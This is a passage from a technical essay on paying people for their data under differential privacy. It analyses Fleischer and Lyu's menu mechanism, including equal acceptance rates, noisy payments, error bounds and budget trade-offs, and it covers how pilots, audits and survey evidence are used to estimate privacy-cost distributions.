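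This comparison doesn't involve anyone else's behaviour, because the payment depends only on the person's own type and the buyer fixes ε in advance. But Fleischer and Lyu claim only that the menu is Bayesian incentive compatible, because refusing causes no privacy loss only if it reveals nothing about the person's type. Whether it does depends on how often people of each type refuse, so the cost distributions must be right and other people must decide truthfully.

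In their model, a person bears the full cost ε · v whenever the buyer learns anything about her type. If the buyer could also learn something about her type from a refusal, the woman with a v of $130 would lose $13 by refusing and only $3 by accepting the $10. She would accept any positive payment, and so would everyone else.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose the buyer initially gives a person probability π_j of being type j. Everyone refuses with probability 1 − c, whatever their type, so by Bayes' rule the probability after a refusal is

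π_j · (1 − c) / [(π_1 + π_2 + …) · (1 − c)] = π_j.

The result holds whatever the buyer believed at the start. The buyer learns only the types of people who accept, and each of them expects a payment of at least ε · v. The menu therefore satisfies perfect data privacy.

The buyer learns something about the costs of people who refuse. Their average v is $90, compared with $60 in the whole database. Fleischer and Lyu allow this because it reveals nothing about anyone's type. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2011) instead treats v itself as private information. By that standard, people who refuse lose some privacy without being paid.

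A buyer who knows more about a person may also learn more from her refusal. Suppose smokers with the condition accept 40% of the time and smokers without it 50% of the time. If the buyer knows that a person smokes and thinks she has a 20% chance of having the condition, her refusal raises that estimate to 23.1%. Treating each combination of attributes as a type prevents this, and also removes the bias in counts of smokers.

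The buyer checks the records of people who accept and learns their types with certainty. The payment fairly compensates them for what outsiders can infer from the published estimate, a privacy loss at level ε, but not for what the buyer could do with the records themselves. Sellers therefore still have to trust the buyer to keep their records confidential.

### What outsiders can learn

To show that the estimate is ε-differentially private, Fleischer and Lyu change one person's type, draw her a new cost from the new type's distribution, and hold everyone else's costs fixed. Everyone else responds as before, so the number of people with the condition who accept changes by at most 1. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε then keeps the probability of any noisy count within a factor of e^ε. Dividing by c and replacing impossible values use only the noisy count, so they reveal nothing more. The argument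 works whatever other people's costs are, so it holds even if the buyer has the distributions wrong.

Exact payments of $10 and $5 would give away a person's type to anyone who saw her bank statement. To hide it, Fleischer and Lyu pay each person of type j who accepts

ε · (α_j + Lap(γ/ε)),

where γ is the gap between the highest and lowest thresholds and Lap(b) is Laplace noise of scale b. In the example, γ is $50, so the noise inside the brackets has a scale of $500. Multiplying by ε gives noise with a scale of $50 on the payment itself. The average payments are only $5 apart, a tenth of that scale, so any given amount is at most e^0.1 times as likely for one type as for the other. If an outsider knows that a person sold her data and gives her a 20% chance of having the condition, seeing her payment can only move that chance to somewhere between 18.4% and 21.6%.

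People who refuse receive exactly zero, and that payment has to be equally likely for both types. This part of the proof does depend on the distributions being correct. If only 40% of people with the condition accepted, they would be 1.2 times as likely to receive zero as people without it, but ε = 0.1 allows a factor of only 1.105.

An outsider who sees both the estimate and the payment can combine them. Pai and Roth give the standard rule that two ε-private outputs are together 2ε-private. The menu can reach this limit. When the noise pushes both the count and the payment upwards, each is e^ε times as likely if the person has the condition as if they don't, so the pair is e^(2ε) times as likely, or 1.22 times at ε = 0.1.

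At a privacy level of 2ε, the woman with a v of $80 could lose $16, which is more than her average payment of $10. To fix this, the buyer could double the average payments to $20 and $10, which would raise the expected bill to $60,000, or make each output twice as private, which would double the noise on the count. Either change would also double the scale of the payment noise, to $100.

### People who end up owing money

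Even at a scale of $50, the noise is much larger than the payments. About 41% of the people with the condition who accept, and 45% of those without it, would get a negative payment and so owe the buyer money. About 2,200 of the 5,000 sellers would be in this position, owing $50 each on average. The noise mostly cancels out across sellers, so the buyer's expected bill is $30,000, with a standard deviation of about $5,000 from the noise.

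The menu is therefore interim but not ex post individually rational. Sellers with the condition gain $5 on average and sellers without it gain $2.50, but many of them lose far more than these amounts. A smaller ε worsens this problem, because the average payments shrink with ε while the noise scale stays at γ.

The buyer could cancel the debts by replacing negative payments with zero. This keeps the payments private but raises their averages to $30.47 and $27.62, which exceed the highest privacy cost of either type. All 10,000 people would accept, and the buyer would pay about $282,000, more than the $200,000 needed to pay everyone a flat $20.

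Changing the kind of noise cannot solve this problem. Under the definition of differential privacy that Pai and Roth use, if payments are never negative, changing a person's type can change her average payment by a factor of at most e^ε. If people with the condition get $10 on average, people without it who accept at the same rate must get at least $9.05. But equal acceptance rates below 100% require one payment to be twice the other, so the buyer would have to pay enough for everyone to accept. The averages would be at least $20 and $18.10, for a total of about $184,800.

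Noisy payments also cause trouble if people dislike risk. Fleischer and Lyu assume that people care only about their expected gain, but here that gain is a few dollars and the payments have a standard deviation of about $71. Suppose everyone would give up $2.50 to avoid the noise. The payments are then worth $7.50 to people with the condition and $2.50 to those without it, so 37.5% of the first group and 25% of the second accept. The buyer gets 750 records from people with the condition and estimates 1,500 cases instead of 2,000. A refusal also becomes informative, lowering the chance that a person has the condition from 20% to 17.2%. Adding $2.50 to both payments would fix this, but the buyer would need to know how much people dislike risk and whether that varies by type.

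Chen, Chong and colleagues (2011) face a similar difficulty in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, where they design private ways to make group decisions. They could limit what payments reveal by collecting them very rarely and making them correspondingly larger. They reject this because the payments would be enormous and they could not reasonably assume that people are indifferent to the risk.

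A better solution is to pay people through a channel outsiders cannot see. In their 2011 paper, Nissim and colleagues assume that cryptography or some other technique hides individual payments. Chen and colleagues also consider secret payments reasonable, but warn that the amount one person has to pay can reveal what other people reported. The menu avoids this problem because each payment depends only on the recipient's own type.

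With hidden payments, the buyer can pay exactly $10 and $5. Nobody owes money, and no truthful seller is paid less than her privacy cost. Outsiders see only the estimate, so the privacy level is ε instead of 2ε. One person's record can change the total bill by at most $10, so if the buyer also has to publish the total, adding Laplace noise with a scale of $100 would make it ε-private. The total and the estimate together would again be 2ε-private.

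### Whether ε · v is the right cost

Nissim and colleagues argue in their 2011 paper that ε · v is only an upper limit on a person's loss, because ε measures the worst effect her data could have and the typical effect may be much smaller. In their 2014 paper, they give the example of a buyer who publishes a noisy count of the people with a certain condition, leaving one person out, and publishes a noisy version of that person's record only if the count is zero. Her privacy level is ε, but if about 2,000 of the others have the condition, the count will almost certainly not be zero and she loses practically nothing.

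The menu provides another example. The estimate counts only people with the condition, so it doesn't depend on whether a person without it accepts or refuses. If payments are hidden and she cares only about what outsiders learn, she loses nothing by selling her data and will accept any positive payment. All 8,000 people like her would accept the $5, so a refusal would prove that a person has the condition. Some people with the condition and high privacy costs might then accept just to hide it, which would bias the estimate. Fleischer and Lyu rule this out by assuming that a person loses ε · v whenever the buyer learns her type, even if the published estimate doesn't change.

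Some guarantees hold even if ε · v is only an upper limit. Anyone whose payment covers ε · v still gains on average by accepting, and the estimate is still private because its privacy depends only on the noise. But people may also accept when the payment is below ε · v. Acceptance rates can then differ between types, which biases the estimate and makes refusals informative.

Nissim and colleagues (2014) point out that Ghosh and Roth's auctions are also no longer truthful in this case, because the proofs assume that people lose exactly ε · v. The 2014 scheme stays truthful for the people it pays, because it pays each of them at least 2ε · v and lying can improve a person's privacy by no more than that.

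A buyer using a menu can avoid the problem by redefining F_j(x) as the share of people of type j who would accept a payment of x at the chosen privacy level, for whatever reason. The buyer can then set payments that equalize acceptance rates without a formula for privacy loss. However, the buyer cannot infer from these distributions what people would accept at a different privacy level.

Ligett and Roth object that any model in which a person's cost depends only on ε has unrealistic consequences. Suppose a surveyor stops a woman in the street, offers her $100 for her data, and promises that both the data and her decision will have ε-differential privacy. In such a model, her cost is the same whether she accepts or refuses, because the privacy level is the same. She would therefore accept even one cent, and even if she refused, she would bear the full cost because the surveyor had asked.

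Their alternative separates the privacy level of her decision, ε₁, from that of her data, ε₂. She bears the cost of a privacy loss of g(ε₁) if she refuses and ε₂ + g(ε₁) if she accepts, where g measures how much her decision reveals about her type. If only people with the condition refuse, the decision reveals as much as the data would, and g(ε₁) equals ε₁. Under the menu, the decision is unrelated to type, so g(ε₁) is zero. Refusing then costs her nothing and accepting costs her ε₂ · v, as in Fleischer and Lyu's model, so all the menu's guarantees still hold.

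Another possible measure of privacy loss is mutual information, the average amount by which the outcome reduces uncertainty about a person's type. Nissim and colleagues (2011) criticise this measure with an example in which Alice makes Bob a sandwich. Bob is equally likely to prefer rye or wholewheat, and wants to keep his preference secret. The mutual information is one bit if he answers honestly and zero if he answers at random. But Alice hears each answer half the time in both cases. If she doesn't know how he chooses his answers, she can't tell the two cases apart, so it is odd to say that he loses privacy only when he is honest.

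Chen and colleagues let the cost depend on the outcome. In their model, an outcome costs a person little if it would have been about equally likely whatever she had reported. Let r be the largest ratio between the probabilities of that outcome under any two of her possible reports. The cost is at most K(r), where K is a function that approaches zero as r approaches 1. They show that the expected privacy costs of two reports differ by at most

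2 · K(e^ε) · d,

where d is the largest difference that the choice of report makes to the probability of any set of outcomes. For instance, a voter has almost no chance of changing the result of a lopsided election, so d is tiny and her vote costs her almost no privacy. People also no longer accept every positive payment, because accepting can change which outcomes are likely.

For the menu with hidden payments, let K(r) = v · ln r, so K(e^ε) = ε · v. If a person with the condition accepts, the count rises by 1, and d is at most 1 − e^(−ε/2), or about 0.049 at ε = 0.1. If v is $100, accepting costs her at most $0.98, compared with $10 in the linear model. For a person without the condition, d is zero, so accepting costs her nothing.

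All 10,000 people would therefore accept the $10 and $5 payments. Nobody would lose by accepting, and the estimate would still be private. But the buyer would spend $60,000 instead of $30,000 and report about 4,000 cases after dividing by the planned acceptance rate of 0.5. If the buyer lowered the payments until some people with the condition refused, those without it would still accept any positive amount, so a refusal would again prove that a person has the condition.

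## Choosing the acceptance rate and the privacy level

Before publishing a menu, the buyer chooses the acceptance rate c and the privacy level ε. Raising either makes the estimate more accurate but increases the total payment. Under Fleischer and Lyu's assumption that a seller loses exactly ε · v, the buyer can calculate both effects in advance.

### A bound on the error

Each of the n₁ people with the condition accepts with probability c, independently of the others. The number who accept therefore has variance n₁c(1 − c). Laplace noise of scale 1/ε adds a variance of 2/ε². The estimate divides the noisy count by c, which divides the variance by c², so the variance of the estimate is

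n₁(1 − c)/c + 2/(ε²c²).

The first term comes from sampling, meaning chance variation in who accepts, and the second comes from the privacy noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lands √3 or more standard deviations from its average at most a third of the time. With probability at least 2/3, the error is therefore below

√(3 · [n₁(1 − c)/c + 2/(ε²c²)]).

In the running example, with c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, sampling contributes 2,000 to the variance and noise contributes 800. The bound is √8,400, or about 92 cases.

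This bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution. In the example, the error reaches 92 only about 8% of the time, and a third of errors exceed about 50. Ghosh and Roth instead use the exact shape of the Laplace distribution. Laplace noise of scale b exceeds 1.10b in size a third of the time, whereas Chebyshev's inequality bounds that threshold at 2.45b.

### What a higher acceptance rate costs

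In the running example, the 2,000 people with the condition accept at rate c and receive ε · 200c each, and the 8,000 people without it accept at the same rate and receive ε · 100c. The expected bill is therefore $1,200,000 · ε · c². At ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Acceptance rate | Payments (type 1, type 2) | Expected bill | Variance from sampling | Variance from noise | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
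| 0.25 | $5.00, $2.50 | $7,500 | 6,000 | 3,200 | 166 |
| 0.50 | $10.00, $5.00 | $30,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 92 |
| 0.75 | $15.00, $7.50 | $67,500 | 667 | 356 | 55 |
| 0.90 | $18.00, $9.00 | $97,200 | 222 | 247 | 38 |
| 0.98 | $19.60, $9.80 | $115,248 | 41 | 208 | 27 |
| 1.00 | $20.00, $10.00 | $120,000 | 0 | 200 | 24 |

The bill grows with the square of c because a higher rate means both more sellers and a larger payment to each.

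The buyer could raise ε instead, but that reduces only the noise. At c = 0.5, doubling ε to 0.2 doubles the bill to $60,000 and lowers the bound from 92 to 81. Spending the same $60,000 to raise the acceptance rate to 0.71 lowers the bound to 61. If c stays at 0.5, no value of ε can bring the bound below 77.

### When the error is of order 1/ε

Fleischer and Lyu describe their mechanism as O(1/ε)-accurate, which means that the error is at most a constant multiple of 1/ε, however large the database. This holds only if the sampling variance is no larger than the noise variance. Since the buyer doesn't know n₁, they impose the condition for the worst case, in which all n people have the condition:

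n · c(1 − c) ≤ 2/ε².

At ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 200, so with 10,000 people c must be at least 0.98. (A rate below 0.02 also meets the condition, but dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies the noise.) The buyer must therefore pay each type about 98% of its highest privacy cost.

The condition allows only about 200 people to refuse, whatever the size of the database. With a million people, c would have to be 0.9998. If the buyer kept c at 0.5 and the database grew a hundredfold in the same proportions, the bound would rise from 92 to 776, but the true count would rise to 200,000, so the bound would be a smaller share of it.

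The condition holds at every acceptance rate if ε is at most √(8/n), or 0.028 in the example. But the noise is then so large that the bound at c = 0.5 is about 190.

### Costs without an upper limit

With uniform costs, raising c from 0.5 to 0.98 roughly doubles each payment. Other distributions can make the increase far more expensive. If the median v stays at $100 for people with the condition and $50 for people without it, c = 0.5 still costs $30,000. With exponentially distributed costs, reaching c = 0.98 then requires payments of about $56 and $28, for a total of about $332,000. With a much heavier-tailed distribution, F(v) = v/(v + median), the payments rise to $490 and $245, and the total to about $2.9 million. Neither distribution has an upper limit, so the total depends on how quickly high costs become rare.

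Survey evidence suggests that real tails can be heavy. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would accept for various parts of their data. About 20% of valuations were above $100, the highest price on offer. Depending on the price list they saw, 15.5% or 21.2% of people gave extremely high values, such as refusing to share at any price. Respondents were valuing the data itself, which would go to researchers and advertisers, so fewer might refuse to contribute to a noisy count.

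If 15.5% of people with the condition would refuse any payment, the acceptance rate c cannot exceed 0.845 for them. The menu needs equal acceptance rates, so c cannot exceed 0.845 for anyone else either. At ε = 0.1, the bound is then at least 44.

Still, refusals add limited error to the estimate. At c = 0.5, 1,000 people with the condition refuse, but the error bound from sampling alone is 77. The fixed-budget scheme of Nissim and colleagues would miss all 1,000 if their costs were above its limit. The menu does better because the buyer knows what share of each type will refuse and can correct for it.

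### Buying a fixed accuracy

A buyer who wants an error bound of k can use Fleischer and Lyu's settings:

c = 1/(1 + k²/6n) and ε = 2√3/(k · c).

If everyone had the condition, these values would make the sampling variance and the noise variance k²/6 each, so the error bound would be k. The bound is lower when fewer people have the condition.

For k = 92, the settings are c ≈ 0.876 and ε ≈ 0.043. The menu pays $7.53 and $3.77, and the expected bill is about $39,600. A menu with c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 costs $30,000 and has a bound of 92, but that bound depends on there being 2,000 cases. If all 10,000 people had the condition, it would be 180.

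A buyer who correctly guessed that n₁ is 2,000 could pay even less. With uniform costs, the cheapest acceptance rate for a given k is

c = 3n₁ / (2n₁ + 2k²/3),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For k = 92 this gives c ≈ 0.62 and ε ≈ 0.057, at a cost of about $26,300. If the guess were wrong and everyone had the condition, the bound would be 152.

Protection against a wrong guess accounts for less than half of the $13,300 difference between $39,600 and $26,300. The rest arises because Fleischer and Lyu split the variance equally between sampling and noise, which isn't the cheapest split here. If the buyer set c = 1 and ε = 0.027, everyone would accept, so there would be no sampling error, and the noise alone would give a bound of 92 for any n₁. This would cost about $32,000. Using the exact Laplace distribution instead of Chebyshev's inequality would allow an ε of 0.012 and cut the cost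 to about $14,300.

That last menu pays only $2.39 and $1.19. These payments are enough in theory because costs are assumed to be proportional to ε, but real people may also want to be paid for their time. The menu also requires costs to have an upper limit, since otherwise no payment would be high enough for everyone to accept.

Hsu and colleagues find a similar advantage in buying a little privacy from many people. They compare two studies that estimate a proportion from people's film ratings to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The study without differential privacy needs at least 115 participants and costs about $575, if it exposes one participant in 500 and exposure costs that person $2,500. The private study, with ε = 0.0083, needs about 20,000 participants but costs only about $40. These figures also exclude payment for participants' time, which would add far more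 to the cost of the private study.

This result requires low privacy costs. For the same accuracy target and a $30,000 budget, Hsu and colleagues find that no combination of ε and sample size works for their study of smokers, who face a much larger expected loss.

### Working within a fixed budget

For a buyer who starts with a budget B, Fleischer and Lyu set

c = (1 + √(1 − 8/(ε²n))) / 2,

which again makes the two variances equal if everyone has the condition. The buyer then chooses ε so that

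ε · α · c · n = B,

where α is the highest cost threshold for any type. Since α depends on c, the buyer has to solve the two equations together. The resulting error bound is 2√3 · αn/B, so doubling the budget would halve it if α stayed the same. In practice α rises with c, and the gain is smaller.

With $30,000, the solution is c ≈ 0.70 and ε ≈ 0.031, which guarantees a bound of 161 for any number of cases. The left side of the budget equation is the expected bill if everyone who accepts receives the highest payment. Most people receive half that, so the expected bill is $18,000, and with 2,000 cases the bound is 125. A buyer who knew there were about 2,000 cases could plan to spend the whole $30,000. The best settings would then be c ≈ 0.68 and ε ≈ 0.054, with a bound of 85. With either pair of settings, the budget holds only on average, since more people than expected may accept.

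### Other limits on the privacy level

These calculations treat ε as something to buy, but ε also determines how much privacy the people in the database are promised. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose limiting an adversary's odds of learning the sensitive fact, then converting that limit into ε.

A simple version of this conversion uses the fact that, under differential privacy, an output can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. In the running example, a person initially has a 20% chance of having the condition, or odds of 1 to 4. If the buyer wants no published estimate to raise that chance above 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, then e^ε can be at most 4/3 and ε at most 0.29.

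Hsu and colleagues show why very large values of ε are dangerous. With a million possible records, a procedure that publishes a targeted person's record 99% of the time if she is in the database still meets the formal definition at ε = 14. If ε is 1/n or less, where n is the number of people in the database, the output hardly depends on the data. For 10,000 people, that means adding noise with a scale of at least 10,000.

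The menu also gives every seller the same ε, although a person who refuses $10 at ε = 0.1 might accept it at ε = 0.05. In *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, Cyffers and Ziani (2026) study how much is lost by using a single level when people demand different amounts of privacy. Their simple method drops the people with the strictest demands and applies one well-chosen ε to everyone else. They compare it with the best known method that weights each person's data by her own privacy level.

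If people demand one of two privacy levels, the simple method's mean squared error is at most four times as large, so its typical error is at most about twice as large. With many levels, the gap can grow roughly with the square of log n in the worst case. But the analysis doesn't cover privacy demands that are related to the data. In the running example, dropping the people with the strictest demands would bring back the selection bias that the menu removes.

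### What equal acceptance rates cost

At c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, $20,000 of the $30,000 goes to people without the condition, even though the estimate doesn't use their records. If the buyer offered $10 to people with the condition and nothing to anyone else, the bill would fall to $10,000 and the error bound would still be 92.

But then only people with the condition would accept, so anyone who learned that a person had accepted would know she had it. The buyer would also learn something about the 9,000 people who refused, without paying them. Of those, 1,000 would have the condition, so a refusal would lower a person's chance of having it from 20% to 11.1%. The extra $20,000 pays for enough other sellers to prevent this.

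This protection accounts for most of the cost when the condition is rare. If only 200 of the 10,000 people had it, the same menu would cost $25,500, and $24,500 of that would go to people without the condition. The error bound would be 55, more than a quarter of the true count.

The buyer can get some statistical value from the other records. The buyer could divide the noisy count by the number of people who accepted, instead of by c, and multiply by n. If 5,000 people accept and the noisy count is 1,005, the estimate is 10,000 · 1,005/5,000 = 2,010. In the running example, this reduces the sampling variance from 2,000 to about 1,600 and the error bound from 92 to about 85, at no extra cost. This change doesn't weaken the privacy of the estimate, because the total number of acceptances is unrelated to people's types.

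The buyer could avoid the extra $20,000 if people with the condition minded being identified but healthy people did not. Someone with the condition who refused would then look more like a healthy person. As long as outsiders could not see who had been paid, the buyer could offer $10 to people with the condition and nothing to anyone else.

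## Estimating what each type would accept

To set a menu with an acceptance rate of one half, the buyer needs to know what payment half of each type would accept. Usually the only way to find out is to run a pilot, asking a small group of people what payment they would want for their data. People have little reason to answer carefully or honestly if nothing depends on their answers, so experimenters tie the answers to real sales.

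### Three ways to measure a privacy cost

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, a person states the least she would accept for her data, and the experimenter then draws a payment at random. If the draw is higher than her stated minimum, she sells her data for the payment drawn. Otherwise she keeps it and gets nothing. Suppose her true minimum is $8. If she says $12 and the draw is $10, she misses a sale that would have gained her $2. If she says $5 and the draw is $6, she sells at a loss of $2. Her answer affects whether she sells but not the price, so she does best to state her true minimum.

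A reverse second-price auction is similar, but uses a rival's bid in place of the random draw. Everyone bids the least they would accept, and the lowest bidder sells at the second-lowest bid. The experimenter sees all the bids and can use even the losing ones to estimate the distribution.

The experimenter can also offer each person a single randomly chosen price to take or leave, as in the Chicago antibody study. Each answer shows only whether a person's cost is above or below one price, so this method needs more people. But it has them accept or refuse an offer, as they will when they face the menu. Lin (2020), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, avoids BDM because earlier work found that its results are closer to what people say about privacy than to what they do.

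*The Willingness to Sell Personal Data* (Benndorf and Normann, 2018) reports laboratory experiments in which about one person in six refused to sell at all and a similar share sold for €2.50 or less. *What Is Privacy Worth* also finds that valuations cluster at both extremes.

The shape of the cost distribution matters because it determines how much harm a wrong payment does. In the running example, costs for people with the condition are uniform between $0 and $20, so a payment that is $1 too low loses 5% of them and lowers the estimate by 200 cases. If instead 40% of them had costs below $2, 40% had costs above $18, and the rest were spread evenly in between, the same mistake would lower the estimate by only 50 cases near the middle but by far more inside one of the clusters.

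### Evidence that costs depend on type

*Valuating privacy* (Huberman, Adar and Fine, 2005) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, people put a price on a private fact before revealing it to a group. The facts were weight and age, according to Grossklags and Acquisti (2007). The method was a reverse second-price auction, according to the study's abstract as quoted in Slashdot's *Weighing the Value of Privacy*. The price a person asked rose linearly with how undesirable she believed her trait to be. People who differed slightly from the group in a socially desirable direction asked for less. However, the sellers risked embarrassment in front of their peers, and a noisy count of 10,000 people carries much less of that risk.

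Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022), in *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, used BDM to ask 4,149 American Facebook users what they would want for all their Facebook data, including private messages. The median was $750, but about a quarter wanted $10,000 or more. The median was $1,000 for men and $558 for women, and $1,000 for White users and $500 for Black users. The differences remained after adjusting for income, education, age, Facebook use and beliefs about privacy.

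If gender were the type and the buyer wanted half of each group to accept, the buyer would post those medians, $558 for women and $1,000 for men. The amounts are large partly because people were selling raw data, without differential privacy.

Lin's experiment explains why the payment a person would accept might depend on her type. Lin separates an intrinsic preference for privacy, which is a taste, from an instrumental one, which is the money a person expects to lose if a company learns her type. Participants first answered a market survey that included personal questions, such as their income and whether they had children. She then asked whether they would share each answer with a smartwatch maker in return for a better chance of winning a gift card. Lin therefore had the answers even of people who refused to share them, which a buyer normally would not. For some participants, the reward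 also depended on whether their answers showed that they were likely customers, with a high income and plans to buy a digital device.

Participants' beliefs about what they stood to gain or lose in this way were roughly right. But intrinsic preferences varied more and did more to determine who shared. This means that a buyer cannot safely guess which type will ask for more. Let σ_T and σ_I be the standard deviations of the instrumental and intrinsic costs, and ρ the correlation between them. Lin proves that people with more to lose from disclosure are under-represented, as one would expect, only if

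ρ + σ_T/σ_I > 0.

The condition is that a person's total cost tends to rise with the instrumental part. If the standard deviations are $2 and $5, a correlation below −0.4 reverses the selection, so the people with the most to lose are over-represented. That could happen if people with the medical condition feared higher insurance premiums but no longer minded who knew about their health.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) also creates a financial cost of disclosure inside an experiment. Participants personalise an AI system with either their preferences or their gender, age and income. In a later bargaining stage, a seller offers them an equal split of the profit, or less if their data has leaked. The experiment uses BDM to measure what people would pay, whereas setting a menu's payments requires knowing the least they would accept.

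### Why a distribution may not carry over

The payment people would accept depends heavily on the data in question, so a buyer who reuses someone else's figures to save money may get the wrong estimate. In *Your browsing behavior for a big mac* (2013), 168 people in Spain valued items of their browsing history at about €7, and facts such as their age and address at about €25.

The payment people would accept may also depend on how their data will be used. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* argues that earlier research looked mainly at who can access data and so missed part of the harm from its resale. But Collis and colleagues told 500 people that their Facebook data would serve either research or commercial purposes, and found no significant difference in price. A cautious buyer would describe the same use and promise the same privacy level in the pilot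 and the main purchase.

The price people would accept can also change after they name it. Collis and colleagues asked people for their prices, then told them either that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per user over three years or that a legal settlement had paid affected users $400 each. When allowed to revise their answers, 28.6% did. Among those who had asked for less than $400 and changed their price, 98.2% raised it. In a check with no new information, only 2.3% of people changed their answers.

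The share of people asking for less than $400 fell from 39.1% to 29.9%. A buyer offering $400 who relied on the old figure would underestimate the number of people to approach by almost a quarter. Women and Black participants were also more likely to revise their asking price, so a news story about data prices could change acceptance rates by different amounts for different types.

### How large the pilot has to be

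Suppose m people with the condition state their costs in a pilot, and the buyer sets the payment so that a share c of them would accept. By chance, the share of the whole type that accepts will be slightly different. Its standard error is about √(c(1 − c)/m), which adds an error to the estimate of about

n₁ · √((1 − c)/(c · m)).

At c = 0.5 with 400 people in the pilot, this comes to 100 cases. Together, sampling and privacy noise in the main purchase have a standard deviation of 53 cases. Including the pilot raises the error bound from 92 to 196.

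Reducing the pilot's error to 53 cases would require about 1,400 people with the condition, and the whole database contains only 2,000. A larger database does not help, because with a hundred times as many people in the same proportions, the sampling error grows tenfold but the error from the pilot grows a hundredfold. A buyer who cannot afford a large pilot may do better with a mechanism that requires less knowledge of costs.

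### What a wrong distribution does

Suppose again that v goes up to $250 for people with the condition, but the buyer believes it only goes up to $200 and so estimates 1,600 cases instead of 2,000. Of the 5,200 people who refuse, 1,200 have the condition, so a refusal also raises the probability that a person has it from 20% to 23.1%.

Other combinations of acceptance rates show that bias and loss of privacy don't always occur together. The last two columns compare the usual estimate with the one that divides by the number of people who accepted, ignoring the privacy noise.

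| Type 1 accepting | Type 2 accepting | Total accepting | Chance of condition after refusal | Estimate dividing by c | Estimate dividing by acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 20.0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 50% | 4,800 | 23.1% | 1,600 | 1,667 |
| 50% | 40% | 4,200 | 17.2% | 2,000 | 2,381 |
| 40% | 40% | 4,000 | 20.0% | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 52.5% | 5,000 | 24.0% | 1,600 | 1,600 |

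The usual estimate depends only on how many people with the condition accept. A refusal reveals information about a person's type only if the types accept at different rates. If both types accept less often than planned but at the same rate, refusals still reveal nothing about type, and dividing by the number of acceptances removes the bias in the estimate.

When the rates differ, a refusal gives information about a person's type, so people who refuse lose privacy without being paid. In the $250 example, the average privacy cost is $17.50 for refusers with the condition and $7.50 for those without it. If each bears the full cost, as Fleischer and Lyu assume whenever the buyer learns something about a person's type, the uncompensated losses total $51,000. A buyer who still believes the wrong distribution will not draw this inference, but anyone with better information can.

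Sellers also lose protection if outsiders can see their payments. People without the condition are now 1.25 times as likely to accept, and the payment noise can add another factor of e^0.1. Together these give a privacy level of about 0.32 instead of 0.1. For a woman whose v is $80, the possible loss rises from $8 to almost $26, but her average payment is still $10.

### Checking the acceptance rates

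The buyer's simplest check is to count how many people accept. If the distributions are right, the buyer expects 5,000 acceptances, with a standard deviation of 50. In the $250 example, about 4,800 people accept, which is four standard deviations too few and a clear warning that the distributions are wrong.

This check is much weaker when the condition is rare. If only 200 people had it and 40% of them accepted, the total would fall short by 20, which is well within normal variation, even though the buyer would get a fifth fewer cases than expected.

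Errors can also cancel across types, as in the last row of the table. If v ranges up to about $95 instead of $100 for people without the condition, 52.5% of them accept, and the buyer gets the expected total of 5,000 records, with 800 from people with the condition and 4,200 from people without it. A population with 1,600 cases in which both types accept at the planned rate would give the same numbers, so the buyer can't distinguish the two situations from the purchase alone.

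Trying more menus on random parts of the population does not solve this by itself, because each menu gives the buyer two more counts but also two more unknown acceptance rates. The buyer needs outside information, such as a payment it knows everyone will accept. Lin studies a strategy of this kind, in which a company pays a random subset of customers enough to make their data representative. In the $250 example, a flat $25 would attract everyone. The buyer could offer it to 400 random people for $10,000 and estimate the true rate of 20% with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The menu's estimate of 16% would then look doubtful, though it could still be right.

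A more powerful check is to offer the menu to people whose types the hospital already knows. If 400 people with the condition receive the $10 offer, the buyer expects 200 to accept. In the $250 example, only about 160 will, a gap of four standard deviations. With 100 people, the gap would be only two standard deviations. The audit should also include people without the condition, because an error in their acceptance rate can make refusals informative even when the estimate is right.

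If the audit comes after the main purchase, the buyer can use it to correct the estimate by dividing 800 by 0.4 instead of 0.5. This correction removes the bias but adds a standard error of about 122 cases, and it cannot restore the privacy of people who have already refused. If the audit comes first, the buyer can test higher payments and find that $12.50 attracts half of the people with the condition.

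The audit should also count completed sales. Of the 18 people Collis and colleagues selected to sell their Facebook data, four never uploaded it. If the same share of both types dropped out after accepting the menu, the usual estimate would be about 1,560 cases.

### Protecting people in the pilot

A pilot can reveal the information the menu is meant to protect, because an honest answer in a BDM pilot reveals as much about a person's type as any other honestly reported cost. A response to a take-it-or-leave-it offer also reveals something about the person's type, but less.

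If the pilot includes only people whose types the researchers already know, the researchers learn nothing new about type from their answers. But volunteers may care less about privacy than other people do. Lin warns that her participants came from a survey panel whose members may be unusually willing to share, so her figures are lower bounds. Suppose v goes up to only $200 among volunteers with the condition, but to $250 among everyone with it. Based on the pilot, the buyer would then offer $10, which is too little. An audit of the same volunteers would miss the mistake, because it would find that half of them accept. The hospital could instead audit a random sample of its own patients and give the buyer only the acceptance rate for each type.

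When the researchers don't know people's types, they can pay the same amount for every answer. This doesn't change the incentive to be honest, because the payment doesn't depend on the price a person names. In the running example, $20 covers the highest privacy cost, so 800 answers would cost $16,000, more than half the price of the main purchase. But the researchers have to choose the payment before they know the highest cost. If it is too low, the people with the highest costs will stay out of the pilot, and the buyer will again underestimate what they would accept.

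## Paying when only the overall spread of costs is known

To write a menu, the buyer needs a separate cost distribution for each type, so must find people of known type for the pilot. A single distribution for the whole population is easier to estimate because the pilot can be a random sample. *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (Roth and Schoenebeck, 2012) shows that a single distribution is enough for an unbiased estimate, even if the buyer doesn't know how costs relate to types.

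Let x be a person's privacy cost in dollars. The buyer buys her record with probability A(x), pays her at least x, and weights the record by 1/A(x). As before, the buyer can verify the type of anyone who sells.

### A random price for each person

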